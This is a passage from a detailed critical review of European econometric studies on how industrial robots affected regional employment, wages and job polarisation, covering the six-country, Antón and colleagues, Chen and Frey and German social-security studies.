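| Main version | −0.26 | −0.16 | −0.18 to −0.11 |
| Population aged 15 to 64 only | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.28 to −0.06 |
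| British robots only, without Danish ones | | −0.24 | −0.31 to −0.18 |
| Separate constant for each country | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.91 to 0.23 |
| One observation per region | −0.21 | −0.93 | −4.22 to 21.41 |

The choice of population makes little difference to the coefficient. It is −0.15 points among people aged 15 to 64, but this corresponds to about 2.6 fewer jobs per robot, compared with 3.3 in the main version.

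Adding a separate constant for each country poses a more serious challenge to the result, because the regression then compares regions only within the same country. The instrumented estimate shrinks to −0.05 and is no longer significant, with a confidence interval wide enough to include a large loss, no effect or a modest gain. The estimate without instruments is −0.19 and remains significant, so more exposed regions did do worse than others in the same country, but the study cannot establish that robots were the cause.

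When the analysis uses whole regions as units, the instrumented estimate is too imprecise to be very informative, with an interval running from a 4-point fall in the employment rate to a 21-point rise. The estimate without instruments is also negative and significant here.

The researchers also looked for an effect on employment growth and found none, but this is weak evidence against the headline result, which is far too small an effect for this test to detect. Read as a proportion, their instrumented estimate is a gain of 0.9 percent, with an interval from a loss of 6.6 percent to a gain of 14.5 percent. The headline fall of 0.16 points in an employment rate of 48 percent means only 0.33 percent fewer people in work.

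The result for computers gives another reason to doubt the estimate for robots. In the same regressions, each additional million euros of computer and telecommunications equipment per thousand workers is associated with a 2.3-point rise in the employment rate. The average increase in equipment was 1.77 million euros per thousand workers, which would account for 4.1 points of the average 4.6-point rise in the employment rate. More likely, thriving industries both bought computers and hired people. If the regressions attribute general growth to computers, their estimate for robots may also include the effects of other factors.

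The wage results are also inconclusive. If robots reduced the demand for labour, one would expect lower wages too. In one instrumented estimate, wage growth falls by 0.63 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, but the printed interval, from −4.60 to −0.80, does not contain that figure. With separate constants for each country, the wage estimates are slightly positive and not significant. The researchers do not regard the negative wage effect as robust.

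### Dismissal laws as an instrument

The measure of dismissal laws is an index of their strictness from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Each country has a single value, so the index has no influence once the regression includes a separate constant for each country. The estimate of −0.05 therefore depends only on the British and Danish robot figures. This suggests that the narrow interval around −0.16 comes largely from comparing countries, and perhaps from the dismissal laws in particular.

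The evidence is divided on whether strict labour laws lead firms to buy more robots or fewer. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2021), in *Robots and Labour Regulation*, studied 18 European countries and the United States from 2006 to 2016 and found that countries with stronger protection against dismissal adopted fewer robots. The relationship was weaker in industries that use a lot of machinery and other capital. Traverso and his colleagues suggest that firms in those industries had more reason to use robots to limit workers' bargaining power.

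An earlier paper, *Labor Services At Will* (Presidente, 2017), reached the opposite conclusion, that stricter employment protection went with more investment in robots. Presidente suggests that strict laws make it hard for firms to adjust their workforce, so they prefer machines, especially in industries where business conditions change quickly.

Researchers do not need to know in advance whether an instrument raises or lowers robot purchases, but the direction should be the same in every industry. If strict laws lead carmakers to buy more robots and food producers to buy fewer, a single national index is a poor predictor of robot exposure in a region that has both industries.

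Antón and colleagues point out that dismissal laws could still affect employment directly even when the index is taken from 1990, because their strictness tends to persist. The alternative version, the change from 1985 to 2007, has the added problem that it includes any reforms governments made during the study period, which could have changed employment in the same years.

### The problem of having only six countries

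The main version uses one constant for Finland, France, Germany and Sweden, so differences among these four countries still affect the estimate. If German employment grew more slowly than French employment for a reason the controls miss, part of the gap would appear as an effect of Germany's greater use of robots. With only six countries, one or two such coincidences could strongly affect the result.

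The small number of countries also makes margins of error hard to calculate, so the researchers relied on repeated re-estimation, known as a bootstrap. Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters*, show that a standard bootstrap test is approximately correct for a small number of large groups, such as countries, if the data strongly identify the effect in at least one group.

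The British and Danish robot figures might provide that in a country such as Germany, because they predict exposure that varies across German regions. Wang and Zhang also developed a test that works even when the instruments are weak in every group, but it appeared three years after the six-country study.

The regional employment figures for Germany in 1995 are estimates, because that year's survey data identified only the country in which a German respondent lived. The researchers combined the national employment rate for 1995 with the regional pattern from 1999. The study therefore omits any shift in employment between German regions from 1995 to 1999, even though Germany had the most robots of the six countries.

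## Does the result hold in more countries and after 2005?

Antón and colleagues extended the comparison to more of Europe and to a second decade. For 1995 to 2005, they studied 129 regions in 16 countries: Norway, Iceland and every member of the European Union at the time except Luxembourg. For 2005 to 2015, they added Switzerland and 11 countries in central and eastern Europe, for a total of 187 regions in 28 countries.

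They also found that robots reduced employment before 2005, at least in industry. After 2005, however, regions that added more robots gained industrial jobs relative to other regions. The estimates for total employment are too imprecise to establish an effect in either decade.

The main outcome is the working-age employment rate in broad industry, including construction. The instrument is South Korean robot adoption, and regions with more people get more weight in the regression. For Germany in 1995, the researchers used a separate household survey and averaged the years 1994 to 1996. This avoided the six-country researchers' assumption that the regional pattern of 1999 already existed in 1995.

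### Results for 1995 to 2005

The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, in percentage points of the employment rate. In the study, these figures are fractions, so −0.7 points appears as −0.007. Estimates marked † are significant at the 10 percent level, and those marked ‡ at the 5 percent level or better.

| Jobs counted | Separate trends for groups of countries | Controls for imports and computers | OLS | With instrument |
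|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad industry | No | No | +0.3 | −0.9 † |
| Broad industry | No | Yes | +0.1 | −0.9 ‡ |
| Broad industry | Yes | No | −0.3 | −0.7 ‡ |
| Broad industry | Yes | Yes | −0.5 ‡ | −0.7 ‡ |
| Whole economy | Yes | No | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Whole economy | Yes | Yes | −0.5 | −0.8 † |

The OLS estimates for industry range from +0.3 to −0.5, so their sign depends on the controls. The instrumented estimates vary less, from −0.7 to −0.9, and all four are significant at the 10 percent level or better. They are more negative than the OLS estimates, as one would expect if thriving regions gained more robots.

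These effects are much larger per robot than those in the six-country study, although Antón and colleagues call them small. A fall of 0.7 percentage points in the working-age employment rate is equivalent to about 12 jobs lost per robot, compared with about 2.6 in the six-country estimate for people aged 15 to 64. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 22 jobs in the version with all the controls. A loss of 12 jobs per robot is implausibly high, which suggests that the estimate also includes the effects of other problems in regions with many robots.

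The total effect on industry would also be sizable. In the 12 European Union countries with the most robots per worker, average exposure rose from 0.8 robots per thousand workers in 1995 to 2.1 in 2005. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the industrial employment rate by 0.7 points, this increase implies a rate 0.9 points lower than in a similar region without new robots. Broad industry employed 16.2 percent of the working-age population in 1995, so the loss would be more than a twentieth of its jobs.

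Antón and colleagues write that they can roughly reproduce the result of Chiacchio and colleagues when they use the same six countries. They report a correlation of −0.17 between the change in robot exposure and the change in employment. This confirms the direction of the six-country estimate of −0.16 but not its size, because a correlation has no unit and the similarity of the two numbers is a coincidence.

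### Did other sectors make up for the loss?

The whole-economy estimates come from an annex table whose title refers to employment in industry, but the study's text describes the table as covering the whole economy. The text is probably right, because the table has the same numbers of regions and almost the same F-statistics as the main industry table, but different results.

Antón and colleagues compare their findings for this decade with research on Germany, which found losses in manufacturing but none in total employment. Their results are similar in that the effect on industry is significant and the effect on the whole economy mostly is not, but the two point estimates are almost the same. Sector employment rates add up to the total rate, and both sets of instrumented regressions use the same regions and controls, so subtracting the industry estimate from the total estimate gives the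 implied effect on all other sectors. The result is zero in one version and −0.1 points in the other. If other sectors had made up for the loss, it would be about +0.7.

The whole-economy estimate is less statistically significant because it is less precise. Its standard error is 0.6 points in the version without controls for imports and computers, against 0.2 for industry. Employment in shops, offices and public services changed for many reasons unrelated to robots, and the total includes all of that variation. If chance errors in industry and in other sectors are unrelated, the implied effect on other sectors has a margin of error of about 1.1 points in either direction. That range includes gains that fully offset the loss in industry, no effect, and a further loss as large as the one in industry. In a footnote, Antón and colleagues conclude that spillovers between sectors were relatively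 small.

*Does robotization affect job quality?* (Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer, 2022) covered the same decade and estimated the effect on other sectors directly. It found that robots made industrial work more intense but did not measurably change its physical conditions or the skill and freedom it involved. To check that workers had not simply left industry, the study also estimated employment effects in 80 regions of 12 countries, comparing changes over five years instead of ten. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.7 points in industry and raised it by 1.1 points in other sectors, a total increase of 0.4 points.

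None of these three figures is statistically significant. The researchers conclude that robots did not push workers out of industry, although their estimate of −0.7 is the same as the one reported as evidence of a loss in the larger study. It is unclear whether other sectors made up for any loss in industry, because the larger study implies no change in those sectors and this one suggests a gain.

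### What changed after 2005

The next table gives the instrumented estimates for each decade and for the whole 20 years, all with separate trends for groups of countries. "Stacked" means the regression pools the two ten-year changes. The last column uses a single change from 1995 to 2015 for each region.

| Jobs counted | 1995–2005 | 2005–2015 | Both decades, stacked | Single change, 1995–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
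| Broad industry | −0.7 ‡ | +1.7 † | +2.4 ‡ | −0.4 |
| Broad industry, with controls for imports and computers | −0.7 ‡ | +1.1 | +1.2 † | −0.5 † |
| Whole economy | −0.7 | +0.1 | +3.6 ‡ | −0.3 |
| Whole economy, with controls for imports and computers | −0.8 † | −0.9 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The change of sign in industry is probably not due to chance. The estimates of −0.7 and +1.7 differ by about two and a half standard errors, and the OLS estimates differ by a similar number, although the usual standard errors can be too small in studies of this kind. For the whole economy, the instrumented estimates show no clear change. One rises from −0.7 to +0.1, which is less than one standard error, and the other stays at about −0.9. Antón and colleagues describe the effect on the whole economy after 2005 as mostly positive, but that is true only of the OLS estimates, which are +0.9 and +0.1.

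Even with separate trends for groups of countries, the South Korean instrument is weaker in the second decade, with F-statistics of 10 to 19, compared with 43 to 53 in the first. Antón and colleagues think the financial crisis is the reason, because it hit countries differently and the number of robots fell in some industries. Swedish or Finnish robot figures predict exposure after 2005 very poorly.

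Over the whole 20 years, the stacked version suggests that robots created jobs, while the single 20-year change suggests small losses or no effect. One reason for the difference is that the stacked version includes the countries added after 2005 only for their second, more favourable decade.

The stacked estimates also lie well outside the range of the separate estimates for the two decades. In industry, the separate estimates are −0.7 and +1.7, but the stacked estimate is +2.4. In the whole economy, they are −0.7 and +0.1, but the stacked estimate is +3.6. This can happen because the stacked regression constrains every control to have the same effect in both decades. For example, it includes a single trend for Mediterranean countries, even though Spain boomed before 2008 and slumped afterwards. Because they differ so much from the separate estimates, the stacked estimates are weak evidence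 of job creation.

The study comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, which also summarized it for policymakers. Its summary, *The impact of industrial robots on the EU economy* (2020), reports that the new research confirms a positive association between robots and total employment from 1995 to 2015. But only one of the study's four instrumented estimates for total employment over those 20 years is positive and significant, and it is the implausible +3.6. The researchers' own description of the impact of robots became more cautious, from "small and ambiguous" in 2020 to ambiguous and "not robust" in the 2022 journal version by Antón and colleagues.

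### Possible reasons for the change of sign

Antón and colleagues offer several explanations but say they cannot prove any of them. One is that robots displace workers at once, while the gains from higher productivity take years. They cite *The impact of robots on labour productivity* (Jungmittag and Pesole, 2019), which covers nine manufacturing industries in 12 European Union countries. In its simplest model, an extra 0.1 robots per million euros of machinery and other non-computer capital was associated with about 4 percent more output per hour from 1995 to 2007, and about 7 percent more from 2008 to 2015. In its strictest model, the effect was zero in the first period and about 8 percent in the second.

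Jungmittag and Pesole suggest that an industry needs a certain number of robots before it gets the full benefit. But in the simplest model the gap between the two periods is only about one standard error, so it could be chance. The economists Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner found the opposite pattern when they re-examined an influential industry-level study. In an early version of their paper, *Robots at Work?* (2021), they found no effects in the data for 2008 to 2015. In a revised version, the original study's estimated effect on productivity is half as large when they compare only industries that use robots.

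Direct evidence on timing also suggests the opposite, with employment higher at first and lower later. *Heterogeneous Adjustments of Employment to Automation Technologies* (Ciarli, Jaccoud and Petit, 2022) covers manufacturing industries in 144 regions of seven countries from 1996 to 2017. When an industry in a region had 10 percent more robots per worker, its employment was 0.5 percent higher in the same year and 0.1 percent higher after five years, but 0.7 percent lower after 13 years. These are associations, and the early gain may only mean that growing firms hire people and buy machines at the same time. The estimates also cover only jobs in the same industry and region, so they exclude any delayed gains in other sectors.

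The 2005 to 2015 estimates are also hard to interpret as delayed gains, because the regression relates employment to the robots that regions added in those years. Any jobs that robots from the 1990s created after 2005 would affect the estimates only if the same regions bought robots in both decades, and those jobs would then be wrongly attributed to the new robots. The 20-year estimates are a better test because they leave more time for gains to appear. They are closer to zero than the first-decade estimates, which fits a partial recovery, but the differences are within the margin of error.

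The countries added after 2005 may also help explain the change. Robot use grew quickly in Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic while their economies were expanding. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe*, a study of 16 countries from 2000 to 2017, found that robots slightly reduced the rate at which people left or lost their jobs. The effects were generally larger in countries with low or average labour costs, so adding such countries could make the overall result more favourable. But this cannot explain the whole change, because Antón and colleagues still found a positive relationship after 2005 when they used only Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden.

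The evidence from those six countries does not rule out an effect of the financial crisis. According to Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer, the crisis lasted about a year in Germany and Sweden, while employment in Spain, Portugal and Greece was still well below its earlier level in 2015. Germany and Sweden also had many robots, so a regression that compares them with Spain could show a gain from robots that was actually caused by a milder recession. The separate trends for groups of countries remove only part of this difference, because Germany is in the same group as France, which recovered more slowly.

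The building boom before the crisis may have distorted the estimates for the first decade in the opposite direction. Broad industry includes construction, which employed large numbers of people in Spain until 2008 and then collapsed. Spain had fewer robots than Germany, so the boom would make robots look harmful before 2005, and the collapse would make them look helpful afterwards. This would account for both signs even if robots had no effect. Antón and colleagues report similar results for manufacturing alone but do not show the estimates. If those results are as similar as they say, construction is at most part of the explanation.

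Success in export markets could also produce a positive relationship between robots and employment. The VoxEU column suggests that competitive industries may both buy robots and keep their workers, without one causing the other. The South Korean instrument is weaker after 2005, so it does less to rule this out.

Antón and colleagues also suggest that newer robots may raise productivity more or work better alongside people. The data cannot show whether this is true because they count every robot as one unit. Better robots would not necessarily create jobs either, since a more capable machine can also take over more tasks.

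Jungmittag and Pesole estimated larger productivity effects per robot when they assumed that robots depreciate faster. This could mean that newer robots contribute more, but part of the increase arises because faster depreciation lowers the robot count, so the same output is divided among fewer robots.

The last possible explanation is noisy data. German car plants held 27 percent of all robots in the European Union in 2016 but employed less than 1 percent of its workers. A few German regions can therefore strongly influence the result, and anything else that happened there may look like an effect of robots. Random errors in the robot figures would normally pull an OLS estimate towards zero without reversing its sign, so they can explain why the effects are hard to detect but probably not why the sign changed in industry. Of the explanations considered, the uneven boom and crisis have the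 most support, because they could have affected both decades and weakened the instrument.

### Middle-paid jobs

Antón and colleagues tested whether robots contributed to job polarisation, the decline of middle-paid jobs relative to both low-paid and high-paid ones. They defined a job as an occupation within a broad sector, such as machine operators in manufacturing, and ranked jobs by average pay in each country. They divided the jobs into three groups with equal numbers of workers at the start. The table shows the instrumented effect of one more robot per thousand workers on employment in each group, in percent, without controls for imports and computers.

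| Period | Low-paid jobs | Middle-paid jobs | High-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2005 | −1.2 | −5.2 ‡ | −1.4 |
| 2005–2015 | +5.6 | +5.5 | +4.8 |
| Both decades, stacked | +9.8 † | +24.3 ‡ | +14.4 ‡ |
| Single change, 1995–2015 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −0.8 |

The researchers do not regard the first row as firm evidence of polarisation, although it looks like polarisation and fits the six-country finding that people with a medium level of education lost jobs. Their tests suggest that middle-paid jobs did worse than high-paid ones but not clearly worse than low-paid ones, so they prefer the term upgrading, meaning a relative shift towards better-paid work.

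That interpretation fits their OLS estimates (−1.8, −3.0 and −0.3 percent) better than the instrumented ones, which are almost the same for low-paid and high-paid jobs. With only 118 regions, the tests also have little power to detect differences between the groups.

After 2005 there is no consistent pattern. Without controls for imports and computers, low-paid, middle-paid and high-paid jobs gained by similar amounts. With these controls, the gains were 4.6 percent for low-paid jobs, 1.1 percent for middle-paid jobs and 8.3 percent for high-paid jobs, but the gain for middle-paid jobs was not significantly different from either of the others.

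The stacked estimates show the opposite pattern, with middle-paid jobs gaining most. This result is the basis for the statement in JRC's summary that robots had a positive effect on middle-paid employment. But an increase of 24 percent from one robot per thousand workers is not credible, and the instrument is weak, with an F-statistic of 9.9. Antón and colleagues call the results puzzling and cannot explain why they differ so much from the OLS estimates, none of which is significant. When the change is measured once over the full 20 years, the estimate for middle-paid jobs is negative and not significant.

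### Policy and other technologies

Antón and colleagues conclude that the effect of industrial robots on employment so far may not justify regulating them. JRC calls proposals for a robot tax misguided, partly because such a tax could reduce productivity. The estimates support Antón and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, because they are too unstable to show either that robots reduced total employment across Europe or that the effect was close to zero, particularly in industry before 2005.

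Antón and colleagues do not extend their findings to artificial intelligence, chatbots or service robots. They studied industrial robots because detailed data on them existed, and they warn that other technologies "might well have a large and significant impact on employment". More recent work suggests that AI and robots can have different effects. Mammadov (2026) found that more robots were associated with fewer routine jobs, but less strongly where exposure to AI was greater.

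## How did manufacturing and other jobs respond in nine countries?

Chen and Frey estimated the effect of robots separately in each of nine countries, which avoided the problems of pooling them. All nine estimates for manufacturing employment are negative, but only three are statistically significant. In most countries, the estimates for other sectors are too imprecise to show whether new jobs there made up for any loss in manufacturing.

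### Small areas instead of large regions

Outside France, the study uses much smaller areas than the NUTS 2 regions of the pooled studies:

| Country | Areas | Employment data |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 99 municipalities | 1994–2007 |
| Finland | 70 sub-regions | 1993–2007 |
| France | 22 NUTS 2 regions | 1990–2006 |
| Germany | 402 districts | 1995–2007 |
| Italy | 110 provinces | 1991–2011 |
| Norway | 74 economic regions | 1995–2007 |
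| Spain | 50 provinces | 1991–2011 |
| Sweden | 100 local labour markets | 1993–2007 |
| United Kingdom | 352 local authority districts | 1991–2007 |

Some areas drop out of the regressions. The German instrumental-variable estimates cover 319 districts. Probably few or none of these are in eastern Germany, because the instrument relies on employment shares from 1985 and the eastern records begin in 1992.

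Chen and Frey ended their analysis in 2007 to exclude the financial crisis, but the Italian and Spanish figures come from censuses held every ten years. They scaled the employment changes to match the years of the robot data, presumably by counting only part of the change from 2001 to 2011. That part still includes some job losses from the crisis, because the censuses don't show when in the decade jobs were lost.

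The employment rate in this study is the number of jobs divided by the whole population, apparently including children and pensioners. In most of the countries, the figures count jobs where the workplace is, not where the worker lives. If a factory dismisses workers who commute from another district, the rate therefore falls in the factory's district, not in theirs.

Using small areas gives more observations but makes spillovers harder to detect. Chen and Frey note that job losses are concentrated near the factory, while the gains from higher productivity spread much more widely. Their estimates may therefore capture the losses better than the gains.

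### The estimates by sector

The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers on the employment rate, in percentage points. All estimates use instruments and control for Chinese imports. The symbols † and ‡ mark significance at the 10 and 5 percent levels.

| Country | Manufacturing | Other sectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −0.24 | +1.29 | +1.06 |
| Finland | −0.29 | +0.45 | +0.07 |
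| France | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.30 |
| Germany | −0.04 | −0.04 ‡ | −0.08 |
| Italy | −0.21 ‡ | −0.21 † | −0.42 ‡ |
| Norway | −0.84 | −2.33 † | −3.22 † |
| Spain | −0.16 ‡ | +0.18 † | +0.03 |
| Sweden | −0.36 | −0.26 | −0.59 |
| United Kingdom | −0.60 ‡ | −0.31 | −0.94 † |

The estimates for manufacturing and other sectors add up to roughly the separately estimated total. In Italy, a loss of 0.21 points in manufacturing and another 0.21 in other sectors make a total loss of 0.42. In Spain, a loss of 0.16 in manufacturing and a gain of 0.18 in other sectors leave the total almost unchanged. The gap between the sum and the estimated total is largest in Finland, at about 0.1 points.

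If robots had no effect and the nine manufacturing estimates were independent, the chance that all of them would be negative would be 1 in 512. They are not fully independent, because the instruments for different countries share many foreign robot figures. Nine negative estimates are still better evidence of job losses than the three significant results alone, but they do not prove that robots caused the losses, because industries that bought robots could have been cutting jobs across Europe for other reasons.

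Some of the estimates are not very informative. The Danish estimate for manufacturing has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, and the French estimates rely on only 19 regions and a very weak instrument. The German estimate for total employment is much more precise and suggests an effect between a loss of 0.17 points and zero.

Chen and Frey write in their summary that in most of the countries without a significant overall job loss, gains in other sectors seemingly offset the loss in manufacturing. Their estimates clearly support this only for Spain. The gains in Denmark and Finland could be due to chance, and in Germany and Sweden the estimates for other sectors are negative too. The German result also conflicts with research covering the years to 2014, which found gains outside manufacturing. Chen and Frey suggest that robots may have created more jobs after the financial crisis, which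 they left out.

Even in Spain, robots may not have caused the gain in jobs outside manufacturing. Chen and Frey suggest that more productive factories bought more services, such as engineering advice and marketing. But Chinese imports were associated with the same pattern in Spain, a significant loss in manufacturing and a significant gain elsewhere. Imports would not be expected to make local factories buy more services. The industrial provinces may have been shifting towards services anyway. The provinces most exposed to robots also had larger populations and more graduates, so service jobs might have grown faster there even without robots. The regressions control for both, but perhaps not completely.

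Chen and Frey (2024) revised the study in *Robots and reshoring*, dropping France, and reached the same conclusions about total employment in the other eight countries. The revised sector table, *The effects of robots and Chinese imports on manufacturing and non-manufacturing employment*, relates employment directly to the exposure predicted from foreign robot figures, so its coefficients are on a different scale from those above. Their signs and significance are still informative.

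The manufacturing estimates are again negative in every country, and the one for Norway is now significant at the 10 percent level. Outside manufacturing, only the Norwegian loss and the Spanish gain are significant. The losses in other sectors in Germany and Italy are no longer significant, so they are less certain than they appeared in the 2021 results.

*Robots and reshoring* examines two possible reasons for the differences between countries: investment in other technologies that create jobs, and reshoring, in which firms use robots to bring production back from abroad. Chen and Frey found some support for both. In Finland, Germany and Norway, robots had a less negative effect on manufacturing employment where exposure to Chinese imports was higher. This would fit the idea that robots helped factories compete with cheap imports.

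### Robots and Chinese imports compared

Multiplying each coefficient by the average rise in exposure gives a rough idea of how much robots contributed to the decline of manufacturing. The next table does this for the three countries with significant manufacturing losses, in percentage points of the employment rate:

| | Italy | Spain | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in manufacturing employment | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
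| Part attributed to robots | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Part attributed to Chinese imports | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

By this calculation, robots account for about 17 percent of the fall in Italy, 11 percent in Spain and 7 percent in the United Kingdom. Chinese imports account for roughly half in Italy and Spain and about 70 percent in the United Kingdom. These shares exclude any effects common to all areas.

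German employment also fell more clearly with Chinese imports than with robots. Each additional 1,000 dollars of imports per worker lowered the total employment rate by 0.17 points, a highly significant effect. Oddly, almost all of this loss was in non-manufacturing sectors, where Chinese goods did not compete directly.

### The large estimates for Norway and Britain

The estimates for Norway and the United Kingdom are too large to take literally. If half the population has a job, Norway's fall of 3.22 points for each additional robot per thousand workers means that one robot eliminates about 64 jobs. The same calculation gives 19 jobs in the United Kingdom and 8 in Italy.

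Chen and Frey attribute the two large estimates to diminishing returns. Both countries had few robots, and firms tend to install their first robots where the savings are greatest. They cite research showing that an additional robot raises productivity less when an industry already has many. But larger savings should also strengthen the productivity effect and so reduce the net loss of jobs. Chen and Frey accept this but reply that the gains spread far beyond the area where the jobs disappear. This could explain why local gains are small, but not how a single robot could eliminate 64 jobs.

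The size of the estimate is more likely due to the small differences in exposure between Norwegian regions. Exposure rose by an average of 0.3 robots per thousand workers in Norway and the United Kingdom, compared with 2.2 in Italy and Spain. The standard deviation, which measures how much regions typically differ from the average, was 0.35 in Norway and 1.77 in Italy.

If areas one standard deviation above the average in exposure lost 1 point of employment for a reason unrelated to robots, the regression estimates for both countries would wrongly include this loss as an effect of robots. The estimated effect would be about −0.6 points per robot in Italy but almost −3 in Norway, because the same loss is divided by a much smaller difference in robots.

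The gap between Norway and Italy narrows if one compares typical differences between areas instead of whole robots. The coefficient is almost eight times as large in Norway, but one standard deviation of exposure goes with a loss of 1.1 points there and 0.7 in Italy. This argument is weaker for the United Kingdom, where the standard deviation was 0.59, about the same as in Denmark and Sweden.

There are other reasons to doubt the Norwegian estimate. Without the instrument, it is only −0.5 and not significant. Norway also has no industry employment data from before 1990, so the instrument uses local employment shares from 1995 instead of from an earlier decade.

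Almost three quarters of the Norwegian job loss is outside manufacturing. For each factory job lost, nearly three other jobs would have disappeared from the same area, which seems too many for a spillover from a small number of robots. Norway was also in a strong boom, and its employment rate rose by an average of 12 points between 1995 and 2007.

Chen and Frey divided the regions into four groups by predicted exposure. Employment rose by 10.4 points in the most exposed group, but it rose most, by 13.8 points, in the group with by far the highest share of workers in mining, which in Norway includes oil and gas. The regressions control for mining, but an oil boom also creates jobs in shipyards, hotels and building firms, so regions with more robots may have fallen behind partly because they had less oil.

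Annual wage income in Norway also grew about 3.4 percent less for each additional robot per thousand workers. Robots could have caused this by reducing the demand for labour, but the same pattern would also appear if the regions that added more robots had missed a boom that happened elsewhere.

The British estimate varies between studies. An earlier paper by Chen and Frey on the same 352 areas put the loss at 1.18 points, compared with 0.94 in the nine-country study. A later version by Chen, Frey and Presidente put it at 0.5. The British employment data also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The average changes in manufacturing and other sectors add up to a rise of 4.4 points, but the average change in total employment is 2.2.

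### Robots in car plants and elsewhere

A few places with large car plants have some of the highest exposure in the data, including Turin in Italy, Valladolid in Spain, Olofström in Sweden and Solihull in England. To check whether the car industry was responsible for the results, Chen and Frey estimated the effects of robots in car plants and in all other industries separately. The outcome is total employment:

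| Country | Robots in the car industry | Robots in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −0.20 | −1.08 |
| Finland | +5.95 | −0.90 ‡ |
| France | +0.21 | −7.40 |
| Germany | −0.05 | −0.87 ‡ |
| Italy | −0.46 ‡ | −0.93 † |
| Norway | +0.10 | −12.83 ‡ |
| Spain | +0.06 | −1.41 |
| Sweden | −0.59 | −0.44 |
| United Kingdom | −0.61 | −15.98 ‡ |

The effect of robots outside the car industry is negative in all nine countries and significant in five. The effect of robots in the car industry is significant only in Italy. Chen and Frey find this reassuring because it means problems in the car industry alone cannot explain their results.

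Some of the estimates for industries other than carmaking are impossibly large. If half the population was employed, the British estimate would mean that each robot eliminated about 320 jobs. These industries installed far fewer robots than carmakers did, so areas differed little in exposure, and even a small unrelated loss of jobs could produce a huge coefficient. Many of these industries were also under pressure from imports and the long decline of manufacturing, and the estimates probably include some of the resulting job losses.

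The Danish results are also inconsistent. Both types of robot appear to reduce employment, yet the estimate for all robots together is +1.06. The combined effect would normally lie between the two separate ones.

### Which workers were affected

Chen and Frey also estimated the effects by sex, age and education. The estimates for men are negative in all nine countries, as one might expect when 60 to 70 percent of factory workers were men. Only the Italian estimate is significant, and only at the 10 percent level. The estimates for women are mixed, and the only significant one is a gain of 1.24 points in Denmark, similar to the large but imprecise Danish gain outside manufacturing.

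The study concludes that young workers accounted for much of the job loss. The estimates for people aged 24 and under are negative in eight countries, but only the German one, −0.02 points, is significant. Italy is the exception, with a significant gain of 0.16 points for people under 30 and a loss of 0.26 points for those aged 30 to 54. Among people aged 55 and over, employment rose by 0.65 points in Finland and 0.01 in Germany. Chen and Frey suggest that automated factories needed more supervisors and managers.

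The Italian results by sex and age do not add up to the headline loss of 0.42 points. The estimates for men and women almost cancel out, and those for the three age groups add up to a loss of only 0.06 points. This is probably because the headline estimate uses a census of firms, while the breakdown by sex and age uses the population census. Provinces are large, so commuting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The loss in Italy is the most statistically significant of the nine estimates, but it may depend on the choice of census.

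The Norwegian estimates by sex and age are also much smaller than the estimated change of −3.22 points in total employment. Those for men and women add up to −0.4 points. The data by sex and age begin only in 2000, so either most of the loss happened before then or the estimate for total employment is unreliable.

The breakdown by skill leaves out Italy and Sweden. Less skilled workers lost jobs in Germany (−0.04 points) and the United Kingdom (−0.55), and both effects are highly significant. Skilled workers gained jobs only in Spain (+0.16). Chen and Frey conclude that robots, unlike computers, did not generally increase the demand for skilled workers.

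The definition of skill varies too much for a close comparison between countries. Most countries' figures count workers as skilled if they have some higher education, so a German welder who completed an apprenticeship is unskilled. The British figures define skill by occupation, so a welder there can count as a skilled manual worker. The data also have only two skill groups, so they can't be used to test the six-country finding that people with a medium level of education lost the most jobs.

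### Were these areas already losing jobs?

Chen and Frey checked for earlier trends by relating robot exposure to the change in employment in the preceding period. They describe the test as covering the years before 1990, but only the French period ends by then. The others end between 1991 and 1995, and the German period overlaps with the first two years of the robot data.

None of the estimates shows a significant earlier decline. In Germany and Spain, the areas that later became more exposed had been gaining jobs relative to others, by 0.62 and 0.31 points for each additional robot per thousand workers. The German estimate is highly significant and the Spanish one is significant at the 10 percent level, so the test does not rule out earlier differences between areas. A district that had an unusually good decade might have grown more slowly afterwards even without robots.

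In Italy, the earlier trend was −0.19 points, almost half the size of the later effect, but it could be due to chance. Chen and Frey could not test their estimate for Norway, the largest, in this way because Norway has no suitable data.

Controlling for the earlier change in employment barely changed the main estimates. The Italian estimate stayed at −0.42 points, the British one went from −0.94 to −0.89, and the German one from −0.08 to −0.07. Earlier trends therefore do not seem to explain the losses in Italy and the United Kingdom, although this control cannot account for a new problem that began in the 1990s, when the robots arrived.

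## What do detailed records from Germany, Italy and Britain show?

Social security records follow each worker from one employer to the next, so unlike regional totals, they help to show whether plants cut jobs by dismissing workers or by not replacing those who retired. In Germany and Italy, factory workers in industries with many robots stayed with their employers longer than other factory workers did, while fewer newcomers found jobs in manufacturing.

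Germany and Italy show no clear effect of robots on total employment over two decades or more, although the Italian figures for the 1990s alone show a loss. Studies of Britain differ on whether robots raised or lowered employment.

### Total employment over two decades

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses records of all German private-sector employees to compare 402 districts between 1994 and 2014. Exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers in the average district. It rose most in Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi build cars. The paper instruments for exposure with robot adoption in seven other European countries, combined with local employment shares from 1984 where they exist.

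The table shows the estimated effects of one more robot per thousand workers, with controls for trade and computers:

| Measure | Manufacturing | Other sectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the sector's jobs, in percent | −0.47 | +0.72 | +0.07 |
| Change in the employment rate, in percentage points | −0.048 | +0.056 | +0.008 |
| Jobs per robot | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.3 |

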